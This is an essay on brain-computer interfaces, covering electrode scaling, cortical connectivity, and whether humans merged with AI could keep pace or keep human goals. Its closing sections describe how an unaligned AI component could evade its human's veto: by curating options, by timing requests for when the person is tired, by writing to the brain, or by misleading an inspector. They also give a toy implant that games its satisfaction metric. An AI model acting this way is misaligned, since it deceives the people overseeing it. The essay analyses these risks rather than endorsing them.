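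Sixty-four people form 2,016 pairs. If each person had a thousand electrodes and a direct line to everyone else, each line would have about 16 electrodes. A central computer could allocate the channels more efficiently, but then someone would have to decide which signals to pass on, and the data-format problem would return. Bostrom's point about private formats also applies. A pattern that marks an error in one brain may mean nothing in another, so the members would have to learn one another's signals. The cluster would also have to outperform 64 capable people who simply talk to each other.

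### Attaching simulated cortex

Nathan Helm-Burger, who studied intelligence augmentation for a few years before moving to AI alignment, expects much more from computers than Benson-Tilsen does. The cortex consists largely of small repeating groups of 80 to 100 neurons, called microcolumns. Helm-Burger thinks a small artificial neural network could do most of what each microcolumn does, and that engineers could connect thousands of these networks to the parts of the brain that matter for a skill such as mathematics. Perhaps 5 per cent of the brain does most of the processing for a given skill, so expanding that part tenfold would be far easier than expanding the whole brain. Helm-Burger guesses that a tenfold increase in effective brain volume, if it worked at all, would add at least seven standard deviations of ability after about a month of adaptation.

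That guess rests on a weak tendency for people with larger brains to be more intelligent. The tendency comes from brains that grew normally and differ only modestly in size. Simulated cortex would also have to learn to do something useful for its host, and Benson-Tilsen objects that programmers don't know how to write code that transforms neural signals in ways that help a mind.

Machine learning might get round this, since a network can learn a useful transformation that no programmer could write down. *Prosthetic connectivity* describes a model that would read a stream of brain activity, predict what the same neurons will do between a tenth of a second and five seconds later, and feed the prediction back into the brain. *Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world* proposes a similar network, trained both to predict and to write neural activity, though its authors say they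 are not neuroscientists. Prediction is an attractive training target because the brain's own activity supplies the correct answer moments later. But a perfect prediction would only give the brain activity it was about to produce anyway, slightly earlier. That might help the person think faster, but it is harder to see how it would give them better ideas.

The size of the computer might not matter much either. In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025), the machine's capacity can grow without limit, but the flow of information between machine and brain cannot exceed the brain's own capacity:

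$$I_{\text{flow}} \le \Phi_H$$

Here $\Phi_H$ is how much the natural brain can process. Kitamura assumes this limit rather than measuring it, but it fits the rate of about 10 bits per second at which people seem to think deliberately. Past some point, a bigger simulated cortex would add thinking that its host could not follow or direct.

### Catching lapses

The least ambitious devices detect when the brain's performance drops and then intervene. They might need only a few electrodes, and a crude version could sit outside the skull. They should improve thinking because people rarely work at their best for long.

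The best evidence comes from patients who already had implants. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* describes 47 neurosurgical patients who studied and recalled lists of words. When software predicted a momentary lapse in memory, it triggered stimulation of the temporal lobe. Memory improved when the electrode was near a bundle of long-range fibres, and improved most when that site was also well connected to the brain's memory network. In a pilot study of 12 epilepsy patients, targeted stimulation combined with AI improved self-control and mental flexibility (Medical Xpress, 2021). A headset would have to produce such effects using much blurrier signals.

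Benson-Tilsen thinks non-invasive stimulation probably can't raise the limit on insight, because people already reach their peak some of the time without it. That seems right, but it understates the benefit of reaching that peak more often. A scientist who went from two good hours a day to four could get nearly twice as much work done. Problems too hard for the scientist even on a good day would stay out of reach, and those are the problems Benson-Tilsen cares about most.

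### A thousandfold gap

Benson-Tilsen guesses that extra wiring would need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and reaching a million would take about a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings.

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording gathered 56 studies from five decades and plotted the largest number of neurons anyone had recorded at once. The number had doubled about every 7.4 years. As Musacchio (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, they predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and laboratories now record hundreds to thousands routinely. Starting from a thousand connections, the wait is

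$$\text{years} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{connections needed}}{1{,}000}\right)$$

Estimates vary for how long the number of neurons recorded at once takes to double. The Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* puts it at about seven years. *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, cites an updated estimate of six years and reports that Stevenson later got 4.5 to 5.6 years with different statistical models. The post's own model, in which progress speeds up over time, gives 3.6 years for electrodes. For optical recording, which uses light, the doubling time has been a little under two years.

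| Doubling time | Years to 10,000 connections | Years to 1 million | Years to 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 25 | 74 | 130 |
| 6 years | 20 | 60 | 106 |
| 4.5 to 5.6 years | 15 to 19 | 45 to 56 | 79 to 99 |
| 3.6 years | 12 | 36 | 63 |
| 2 years (optical) | 7 | 20 | 35 |

None of these rates would produce a million connections within fifteen years. The optical rate comes closest, but it depends on animals with neurons genetically engineered to glow when active. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) notes that such methods are approaching a million neurons. To use them in people, doctors would have to alter the patient's brain cells and get light through tissue that scatters it.

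The trend also describes research recordings, mostly in animals, and doesn't cover stimulation. Electrode counts in human implants have grown at a similar rate. The first participant in BrainGate, a long-running American trial, received about 100 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first recipient received 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every six years. A company could get ahead of the trend by putting several implants in one person, but six implants would add less than three doublings.

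Brain damage could limit the number of neurons recorded long before the electronics did. Arrays like T15's kill about 200 neurons for each one they record. At that rate, a million recording sites would destroy 200 million neurons, more than 1 per cent of the roughly 16 billion in the cortex. Benson-Tilsen worries that losing even a tenth of a per cent might be too much. With 200 million sites, the losses would exceed the number of neurons in the cortex. Thin, flexible threads should do less harm than stiff needles, but they would have to do far less to make recording on that scale possible.

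### Could far fewer links be enough?

Helm-Burger thinks the figure of a million is wrong, and that half a dozen implants with 1,000 to 10,000 connections each would be enough if surgeons put them in areas that matter for thinking. The main evidence is Rosen and Halgren's count of the brain's own wiring in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* (2022).

Brain scans that track the movement of water along fibres can show which connections are larger than others, but not how many axons they contain. Rosen and Halgren calibrated the scans on the corpus callosum, the bundle joining the two halves of the brain, where anatomists have counted about 370,000 axons per square millimetre. They multiplied that density by the bundle's cross-sectional area in about a thousand people and got 260 million axons on average, or about two for each unit of connection in the scans. They then applied this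 ratio to the connections among 360 areas of the cortex. The median connection had about 6,200 axons between areas in the same half of the brain and about 1,300 between areas in opposite halves. The core areas for understanding and producing language are connected by only about 58,000 axons, fewer than two for each word a typical student knows. In a commentary, *The highways and byways of the brain*, Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022) called the numbers "astoundingly small".

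Language models offer a looser comparison. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, passes 12,288 numbers from each layer of its network to the next for every word or piece of a word it processes. A channel that carries about 12,000 numbers at a time can therefore transmit everything that one stage of a capable system passes to the next. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai et al., 2021) suggests a similar economy in brains, reporting that a few underlying patterns often explain most of the neural activity relevant to an animal's behaviour. Brent Roeder, whose team stimulated the hippocampus to improve memory, gave Physics World the analogy of a waiter whose fingers lift a whole tray while supporting only part of it.

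These comparisons support Helm-Burger less than they first appear to. GPT-3's layers learned together how to use their 12,288 numbers, over hundreds of billions of words of training, whereas an implant would join two areas that had never worked with each other. Most laboratory animals do simple tasks, which may need only a few patterns.

The median in Rosen and Halgren's data also doesn't show how uneven the wiring is. They estimate that 2.43 billion axons run between areas. That averages about 38,000 for each of some 65,000 pairs, six times the median, because a minority of connections are very large. About 13 million axons enter or leave each area, and two areas with few direct links can still exchange a lot of information through their neighbours. Rosen and Halgren think their counts are accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, and note that a rare long-range axon may have an outsized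 effect.

The evidence makes it plausible that a new path between two brain areas needs thousands of connections, which present hardware can nearly supply. Nobody knows how a single new path would affect its owner's intelligence. The brain already has tens of thousands of such paths, and it is unclear which missing one, if any, limits human thought. Experimenters could start investigating this without waiting for a million electrodes, by connecting two areas of an animal's brain and testing whether the animal learns unfamiliar tasks faster.

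### Algernon's law

A more general objection is that if the brain could easily be better, evolution would have made it so. *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) states: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a small genetic change could raise intelligence without any drawback, some ancestor would probably have had it and left more descendants, so an easy enhancement should have a hidden drawback.

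Electronics may well be an exception, because no mutation could have given our ancestors metal wires, radio links or a power supply outside the body. Some of the old drawbacks also matter less now. A brain that burned twice as much energy would have been a serious handicap in a famine, but most people today could just eat more. People may also want to give up some of what natural selection favored, such as having more children, in order to think better.

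But the brain evolved with the limits that engineers want to remove, and it may depend on them. If cutting long-range fibres helps to contain seizures, adding more could help seizures to spread. Stimulating the hippocampus sometimes made memory worse in Roeder's patients. Algernon's law doesn't rule out a large gain from electronics, but it is a good reason to look hard for drawbacks before assuming there are none.

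### Is the electronic route faster and more radical?

Supporters expect electronics to raise intelligence faster than genetic enhancement because implants work on adults, engineers can revise the hardware, and people with better implants might design even better ones.

Implants have a large head start over embryo editing because they can be used in adults. Someone born from an edited embryo in 2030 would be in their twenties before doing any research, while an experienced mathematician could get an implant and go back to work. But this makes implants the faster route only if thousands of connections are enough. If the brain needs a million, implants would reach that number around 2062 at the 3.6-year doubling time, when the child born in 2030 is 32, or in 2100 at the historical rate.

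Trials are slow too. According to Hahn et al. (2025), BrainGate enrolled 14 participants between 2004 and 2019. Neuralink has recruited much faster, but its speech trial alone is due to take three years. Bostrom pointed out that a healthy volunteer would need the prospect of a substantial gain to justify the risk. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than untreated patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. But the first augmentation trials would have to recruit people before anyone knew whether participants would gain anything.

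After surgery, the brain has to learn to use its new connections. To avoid mental damage, Benson-Tilsen would switch on only a few at a time, so that problems show up while they are small. Even at a thousand a day, activating a million connections would take nearly three years. Activating a few thousand might take a week, though learning to use them could take much longer.

Engineers can revise some parts of a device faster than others. Software is easy to update, as Neuralink's fix for Arbaugh's loose threads showed. Adding electrodes requires another operation, which damages more tissue. A headset requires no surgery, so its makers could release a better one every year, but it is also the device least likely to produce a large gain in intelligence.

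Self-improvement can't begin until an implant makes engineers better at engineering, and it would then run into the same delays. Suppose each new generation of implant takes two years to design and three for trials and training. Engineers whose implants let them think twice as fast would cut the design time to one year and the whole cycle from five years to four. Even if design took no time, the cycle would still last three years, so fifteen years would allow five generations instead of three. Smarter engineers might also have better ideas, so that each generation brought a bigger jump, or find ways to learn more from shorter trials, and those effects could matter more than speed.

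The claim that electronics is more radical than genetics is easier to defend. Genetic methods mostly recombine variants that people already carry, and the resulting brain must fit inside a skull. A coupled system has no such size limit and could include kinds of processing that no brain has ever done. This freedom also makes the results harder to predict. Genetic engineers can copy exceptionally intelligent people who already exist, but no one's reasoning has yet run partly on a machine inside the head, so nobody knows whether the first such person would be a genius or only slightly better at remembering lists of words.

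## Whether coupled humans could keep pace with AI

Even a coupled system that made its owner a genius might disappoint the people who want one most. They expect AI to overtake unaided humans and then go on improving, and they hope that humans who join with it can keep up. To keep up, a coupled person would have to improve about as fast as AI does.

### The case for joining

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 with the race between humans and AI in mind. A year later he wrote that its aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other", Fortune (2017) reported. In 2019 he said the company would cure diseases and ultimately "secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI", according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). In 2020 he gave its mission statement as "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em", which Business Insider used in its headline.

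In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk says that humans became much smarter than gorillas and chimpanzees and pushed them into small corners of the world, and that humans could end up the same way. He thinks the link between people and AI has to be fast, because an AI that exchanges terabits a second would get "bored" waiting for people who manage a few bits. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying, "It's like talking to a tree." Inverse reports his view that Neuralink must succeed before digital superintelligence arrives, or not long after, because everything becomes very unstable from then on.

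Altman made a similar case in a 2017 blog post, also titled *The Merge*. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should be one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and said the alternative was for humans to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. His public language has since softened, and The Nation (2026) quotes him as wanting tools that "augment and elevate people".

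Merge Labs, which he co-founded, describes its purpose in similarly gentle terms. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Another founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that a device to help people use very capable AI is "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). Blania expects the work to take many years. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that others in Silicon Valley hope for a future in which people are willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

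The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy has spelled out the argument more fully than Musk or Altman. He calls his programme bci/acc, short for brain-computer interface accelerationism, and explains it in a 2024 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*. He argued that AI runs on silicon chips, which improve exponentially, while brains stay as they are. He thought superintelligence might be three to ten years away, and didn't believe anyone could slow it down, because a single country or company that refused to slow down could dominate the rest. He concluded that millions of people, not just a few, need a fast connection between their brains and silicon.

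In his plan, each person gets an electronic co-processor that starts with perhaps a tenth of the brain's computing power, grows to match the brain, and eventually exceeds it a thousandfold. This is the best version of the merge argument because the coupled person would own some of the rapidly advancing technology and improve whenever it did, rather than getting a fixed increase in brain speed.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, is less sure that this would be enough. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, he imagines everyone directing AI assistants equivalent to a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. He thinks augmenting the brain is "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up" with what they produce, and he expects devices worn outside the skull to provide much of the augmentation. But he says nobody knows whether it will let humans keep pace, and argues that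 they may lose their leading position if they don't try.

### How long an advantage lasts

niplav objects that a brain-computer interface offers only a constant advantage. If it makes people twice as fast or twice as smart when they deal with an AI, the advantage is gone once the AI has become twice as capable. More generally, if AI capability doubles every *T* years, an advantage of *f* times lasts

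$$T \times \log_2 f \ \text{years}$$

If AI capability doubled every year, a twofold human advantage would last one year and a tenfold advantage a little over three. Nobody can measure intelligence on a scale that doubles so neatly, but the important point is that under steady doubling, the time gained grows only with the logarithm of the advantage. Each extra year would require doubling human capability again.

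niplav adds that most merge proposals amount to faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, or inspect its workings, and an implant would let them do the same things sooner. If none of those things makes an AI safe or keeps a human in charge, doing them faster won't help much.

McConaghy's co-processor answers part of this, since its power would grow, but it runs into another of niplav's objections. Once AI is better than humans at most of a task, the human replaces the AI as the one holding the pair back, because the AI has to wait for a slower thinker and translate ideas that may be increasingly alien into terms a person can follow. An AI with no human attached could then outcompete the pair.

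Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, put the same problem to McConaghy, comparing it to taming a skateboard while a sports car runs loose. McConaghy conceded the risk but replied that humans begin with control of nearly all the world's money, factories and computers, so coupled humans would have a head start while independent AIs were still acquiring resources. He thought it an open question whether that would be enough. He also expects people to hand more and more resources over to AI. A company that makes more money by letting an AI decide alone has a financial reason to do so, and such business decisions would shrink the head start even if no AI seized anything.

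### The arithmetic of a slow partner

Computer engineers have a standard formula for this situation, called Amdahl's law. Let *h* be the share of the work that needs the human, and let the machine do the rest *k* times as fast as a human would. Then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{k}}$$

If a human must do a tenth of the work and a machine does the rest 100 times as fast as the human could, the team is about 9 times as fast as the human working alone. An implant that doubled the human's speed would make the team about 17 times as fast. A machine that could do all the work itself would be 100 times as fast, and the team could match it only if the human also became 100 times as fast.

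| Share needing the human | Machine's speed-up | Team | Team, human twice as fast | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 17 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 91 | 167 | 1,000 |

If the human's share of the work stays at a tenth, making the machine ten times faster barely changes the team's speed, whereas doubling the human's speed almost doubles it. This is a strong argument for implants as long as a machine can't do the human's part at all. In that case, the last column describes something that doesn't exist, and the human is the most valuable thing to improve. Once a machine can do that part, keeping a person involved is optional and slows the team considerably.

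The formula doesn't account for quality, and it assumes the two kinds of work can be cleanly separated. It still shows that the merge argument holds only if a sizeable share of the work remains something only humans can do until coupled humans exist.

That share is falling quickly. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. If people had to do all the tasks that agents failed, and the successes took no human time, agents made this work at most about 1.9 times as fast in October. Researchers who were twice as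 fast would have raised that to 3.7. A good implant would therefore still be worth having in an AI laboratory today, if one existed.

AI has improved faster on other measures, such as the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). By comparison, the number of electrodes in human implants has doubled about every six years. These quantities are different in kind, and neither trend can safely be extrapolated very far, but if implants reach healthy researchers in the late 2030s, there may be little work left that needs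 those researchers.

### A shrinking share of the mind

If the human part slows the system down, designers could let the electronic part do more of the thinking. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, 2015) reports the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's objection that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant, and the result would hardly differ from a pure AI. The survey also cites Ray Kurzweil, who favours linking brains to computers but expected it to keep humans level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

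McConaghy's own figures also imply that when the co-processor is a thousand times as powerful as the brain, the brain supplies about 0.1 per cent of the computing. He welcomes this. He imagines a dying 90-year-old with a healthy electronic part who sheds the biological brain as casually as a nail clipping. He hopes that some of the minds of the next century will have grown out of human ones.

That is a coherent hope, but a weaker one than humans keeping pace with AI. A mind that is 99.9 per cent machine could compete with AI because it is almost entirely AI, and its remaining brain tissue would be a handicap. Leaving fewer decisions to the brain would make the system faster, but would also leave less reason to call the result a human who kept up. McConaghy answers that the electronic part would be the person. If it did carry on that person's character and aims, de Garis's point about processing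 power wouldn't matter much, but that depends on whether human goals survive the coupling.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue from timing, comparing coupled humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. A cyborg horse that keeps up with a racing car is possible in principle, but even someone who started twenty years before the first mass-market car would not manage to build one before the first racing car, or even at about the same time. They also doubt that successful coupling would be enough, because a person who could download experiences and run ten computers by thought would still face an AI that did the same ten thousand times faster on a million computers.

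The analogy between humans and horses works well for engineering, since designing a new machine is usually easier than rebuilding an animal. It works less well for politics, because humans still decide how much computing power goes into AI and how fast, whereas horses had no say in whether anyone built cars. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, since their main proposal is that humans use this control to stop AI development.

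### What teams of humans and AI achieve now

Chess is the usual evidence that a person working with a computer can beat a computer alone. IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Rutt recalls that for about 18 years afterwards such partnerships could reliably beat the best programs. Kasparov described one reason in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). Two amateurs with three computers won a 2005 tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, beating grandmasters who had their own computers, because the amateurs were very good at directing the machines' analysis.

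Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Rutt gave the 18-year figure from memory, and he suggested that because AI is improving so fast, a similar period in other fields might last less than two years. A reader's comment on *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum essay, cites the term "cyborg periods" for such intervals. In each field, humans are better than AI at first, then the combination is better than AI alone, and finally AI alone is best.

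McConaghy gave a more encouraging example from his first company, which built software to invent analogue circuits automatically. Engineers told him that many of the designs would never work in the real world. Repeatedly adding constraints to the software didn't solve the problem, so the company turned it into a tool that engineers steered. The engineers knew things about manufacturing that nobody had written into the simulator. Such knowledge keeps *h* high, but it can be written down, or a machine can learn it from enough real circuits.

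Outside chess and chip design, the broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but did worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

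The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. When humans were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a human lowered performance by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both effects. At identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the machine and when to overrule it.

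Some studies suggest that professionals rely too heavily on AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites one in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell. In another study, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

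*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears when the analysis includes only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments had people choose from a list of options after seeing the AI's choice. In the others, where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination came out 0.19 ahead, though that could be chance.

A much larger update found the same overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis can't show that splitting the work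 was the cause. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so individual numbers may contain errors.

None of these people had a brain implant. A coupled system might do better than a person reading advice off a screen, for instance by letting the user feel how confident the AI is. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the earlier experiments. A faster connection alone wouldn't have prevented the radiologists' errors either, because they received the wrong advice clearly. They needed better judgement about when to reject it. An implant that improved judgement could turn some of the losses into gains, but one that only sped up communication might lead people to accept bad advice sooner.

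### If humans only have to supervise

Perhaps coupled humans don't have to match AI, and could instead let it do the work while keeping the power to approve or refuse. niplav suggests that someone connected to an AI might follow its reasoning as it happened and notice undesirable plans. A supervisor doesn't always need to be as capable as the worker, because some results are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a simple program can verify each step of a long mathematical proof.

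But it is harder to check whether a business strategy or a new weapons policy will turn out well for humanity. People would have to understand the plan, and deliberate human thought seems to run at around ten bits per second however the information arrives. Supervision also slows the system down. If human supervision makes up only 1 per cent of the work and the machine is a thousand times as fast as a human, the supervised system runs at 91 times human speed, while an unsupervised rival runs at 1,000 times. Doubling the supervisor's speed raises the supervised system to 167 times human speed. This much supervision could last only if law or agreement held rivals to the same limit.

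Human supervisors would also have to be good at supervising, and the teams studied so far did worst when the AI was the more capable partner. Coupling could therefore be useful temporarily, by extending the period in which human judgement still improves on the machine's. Another comment on *We have to Upgrade* makes roughly this argument: enhancement could keep humans level with AGI for no more than "a few weeks or months", so its main value would be in improving early decisions, such as how to align the first such systems.

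### If AI development slows

The essay's author guessed in 2023 that humans would keep control of AI for about six more years but would need about fifteen to upgrade themselves. By those estimates, the upgrade would be ready around 2038, about nine years too late. Readers were more pessimistic. One, who had left a doctorate in neuroscience to work on AI safety, thought humanity would need a delay of more like twenty years. Another saw essentially no chance of an upgrade within fifteen years, because even a method that already worked in chimpanzees would probably take that long to adapt and test in people.

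A long enough slowdown in AI development would close the gap, but augmented humans would then need to work out how to build AI safely before development resumed, rather than keep pace with it. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares support augmenting humans while calling the race itself "doomed". A reader replying to niplav proposed that people with linked brains could become superintelligent together, using only narrow AI to translate between them, so that nobody would need to build AGI. That might suit the people who were linked, but others could still build it.

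McConaghy rejects a slowdown because one defector could ruin it, and Ball adds that enforcing limits on AI worldwide would take an unprecedented amount of surveillance and coercion. These are serious objections, but they also apply to the merge. Once AI can do the human's share of the work, any developer who leaves the human out gets a faster system than those who keep humans coupled to their machines. Coupled humans could keep pace only if all developers agreed to keep humans in their systems, and that agreement would be about as hard to enforce as a slowdown.

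## Whether a coupled system would keep human goals

A person coupled to electronics who kept pace with AI would have one of the most powerful minds on Earth, so their goals would matter a great deal. An ordinary person's goals come from their brain, upbringing and circumstances, and other people have long practice in judging such goals. Once electronics does some of the thinking, the combined system's goals may also depend on what engineers trained the electronics to do and on how the electronics affects the brain.

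### The argument from human architecture

The main reason for optimism is that augmented humans would start out human. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modestly smarter people pose no major alignment problem, because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as other people, and the smartest people alive already share everyone else's basic prosocial motives. Someone who has been kind for forty years probably cares about other people, but an AI trained to sound human may produce kind sentences for reasons unrelated to kindness.

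Yudkowsky and Soares say the volunteers should be visibly altruistic to begin with, should gain intelligence only slowly, and should work in an institution with well-designed incentives. The volunteers would need to be a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann, which is far short of a vast superintelligence. Even under these conditions, the group might have the usual trouble with members whose interests differ from its purpose, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it reasonable to worry about a power grab.

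The argument is about biotechnology, and it applies to electronics only to the extent that its premises hold there too. One premise is that whatever makes people care about others stays intact and keeps working. Another is that the extra intelligence will serve that concern for others, because the brain that has it is also doing the extra thinking.

An implant that only moves a cursor satisfies both assumptions. Extra wiring between two areas of cortex nearly satisfies them, since neurons still do all the thinking, though a new path might change how strongly fear or sympathy influences a decision. Simulated cortex is harder to judge. The emotional structures beneath the cortex would stay biological, but in Helm-Burger's proposed tenfold expansion, artificial networks would supply about nine-tenths of the capacity for the expanded skill. Nobody knows whether sympathy would influence those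 networks as it influences ordinary cortex.

If the brain connects to an AI that reasons for itself, the argument applies only to the human half. The AI has no human emotions, and the coupled system keeps any alignment problem the AI had on its own. As niplav remarks, using a brain-computer interface to align an AI that is already aligned is trivial.

Electronics also makes the conditions harder to keep. Parents and teachers can see what sort of person a child with edited genes is becoming as the child grows up. A company could enlarge a co-processor overnight, before anyone could see how the change affected the person using it.

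The risk to human goals depends more on whether the electronics chooses among plans, or acts on the brain circuits that control motivation, than on how much of the computing it does. A calculator a million times as powerful as the brain would not change its owner's goals if it only did sums on request, but a few electrodes in a circuit that governs mood can change how a person feels within minutes.

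### Musk's third layer

Musk thinks a close enough connection would make the AI part of the self. Tim Urban explained the idea in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (Wait But Why, 2017), after long conversations with Musk. On this view, the brain already has two layers. The limbic system, a group of older structures, produces hunger, fear and other drives, and the cortex does most of the reasoning. People experience both as themselves, so a hungry person thinks "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". An implant would add a third, digital layer linked to a personal AI in the cloud. When the AI solved a problem, the user would think "I got it", and disagreeing with the AI would feel like being undecided.

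Musk also wants a fast link because he thinks an AI that stays separate is more likely to turn on people, whereas with enough bandwidth "it would be you". Urban found this convincing one night, but it stopped making sense to him the next day while he was explaining it to a friend, and he has gone back and forth since.

The claim about how a merger would feel is plausible. *Consent in flux* (2026) describes Kögel and colleagues' interviews with nine users of brain-computer interfaces. One, Nicole, said a robotic arm became her own arm on about the second day of training. Another was annoyed after a wrong command and blamed poor concentration rather than the machine. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, a study of the first six people to receive an implant that predicts epileptic seizures, four felt more in control of their daily lives, and one felt fused with the device and had a sense of a new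 identity.

But a device can feel like part of its user without serving the user's goals. That feeling may even remove a protection, because people sometimes check outside advice but hardly ever check where their own hunches come from. If a bad suggestion from the device felt like a hunch, the user might defend it as a personal conviction.

niplav calls Musk's comparison leaky, because the limbic system isn't well described as an optimiser that is smarter than the cortex and has different goals. (An optimiser is a system that searches for ways to score higher on some target.) An unaligned AI would fit that description. The cortex and the limbic system also evolved in the same bodies, and for millions of years neither could survive without the other. An AI running in a data centre doesn't depend on its user in that way.

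Musk wants the AI to relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. Even if it did, that would be only partly reassuring, because people often use reasoning to overrule their drives, as when they diet or take bitter medicine. An AI layer might overrule its owner's reasoning just as often, for reasons the owner couldn't understand.

### Why an unaligned part would work around its human

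Suppose the electronic part is a capable AI trained to raise some measure, such as a company's profits, and its human partner can veto its plans. Let *V* be the score of the AI's preferred plan, *v* the score of the best plan the human would accept instead, and *p* the chance of a veto. With the human in charge, the expected score is (1 − *p*)*V* + *pv*. Avoiding the veto would therefore gain

$$V - \left[(1-p)V + pv\right] = p\,(V - v)$$

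The gain is positive whenever the human might block a plan that scores higher than the alternative. This is true for any measure, and the AI needn't be hostile. If the measure captured what the human wanted, the human would have little reason to veto the best plan, so *p* and the gain would both be close to zero.

niplav states this as a general tendency: a system that maximises something its human doesn't want has a reason to remove that human's ability to interfere. It follows that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or isn't a maximiser, and nobody yet knows how to specify a powerful AI of the second kind exactly.

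The AI could remove the human's influence without injuring anyone. It could leave the human in place and present only the options that lead to its preferred plan, or ask for approval when the human is tired. With write access to the brain, it could make the plan feel right. niplav adds that even without write access, the AI might mislead a person who inspects its inner workings by arranging them to give a false impression, for instance that it was suffering from lack of contact with the world. An outsider could use the same channels to control the person, but here the danger comes from part of the system itself.

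This argument assumes a component that plans ahead and has some model of its user. A speech decoder like T15's doesn't pursue long-term plans, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The proposed mergers would connect people to AI systems that do plan, and as those systems became more capable, they would have more ways to get around a veto.

### A device that maximises satisfaction

A simple learning algorithm can cause the same trouble without planning anything. Take an invented example. An engineer builds a closed-loop implant to improve its user's life. Software can't measure a better life directly, so the implant maximises a satisfaction reading decoded from the user's brain. The reading goes up when something good happens to the user, but stimulating the right spot raises it three times as much:

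$$\text{reading} = \text{real benefit} + 3 \times \text{stimulation}$$

The implant has ten units of effort to allocate. Each unit produces either one unit of real benefit, such as a timely reminder to call a friend, or one unit of stimulation.

| Effort spent helping | Effort spent stimulating | Real benefit | Satisfaction reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
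| 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Every unit moved from helping to stimulating raises the reading by two. An algorithm that tries small changes and keeps those that raise the reading will therefore end up only stimulating the user, who feels wonderful but gets no benefit.

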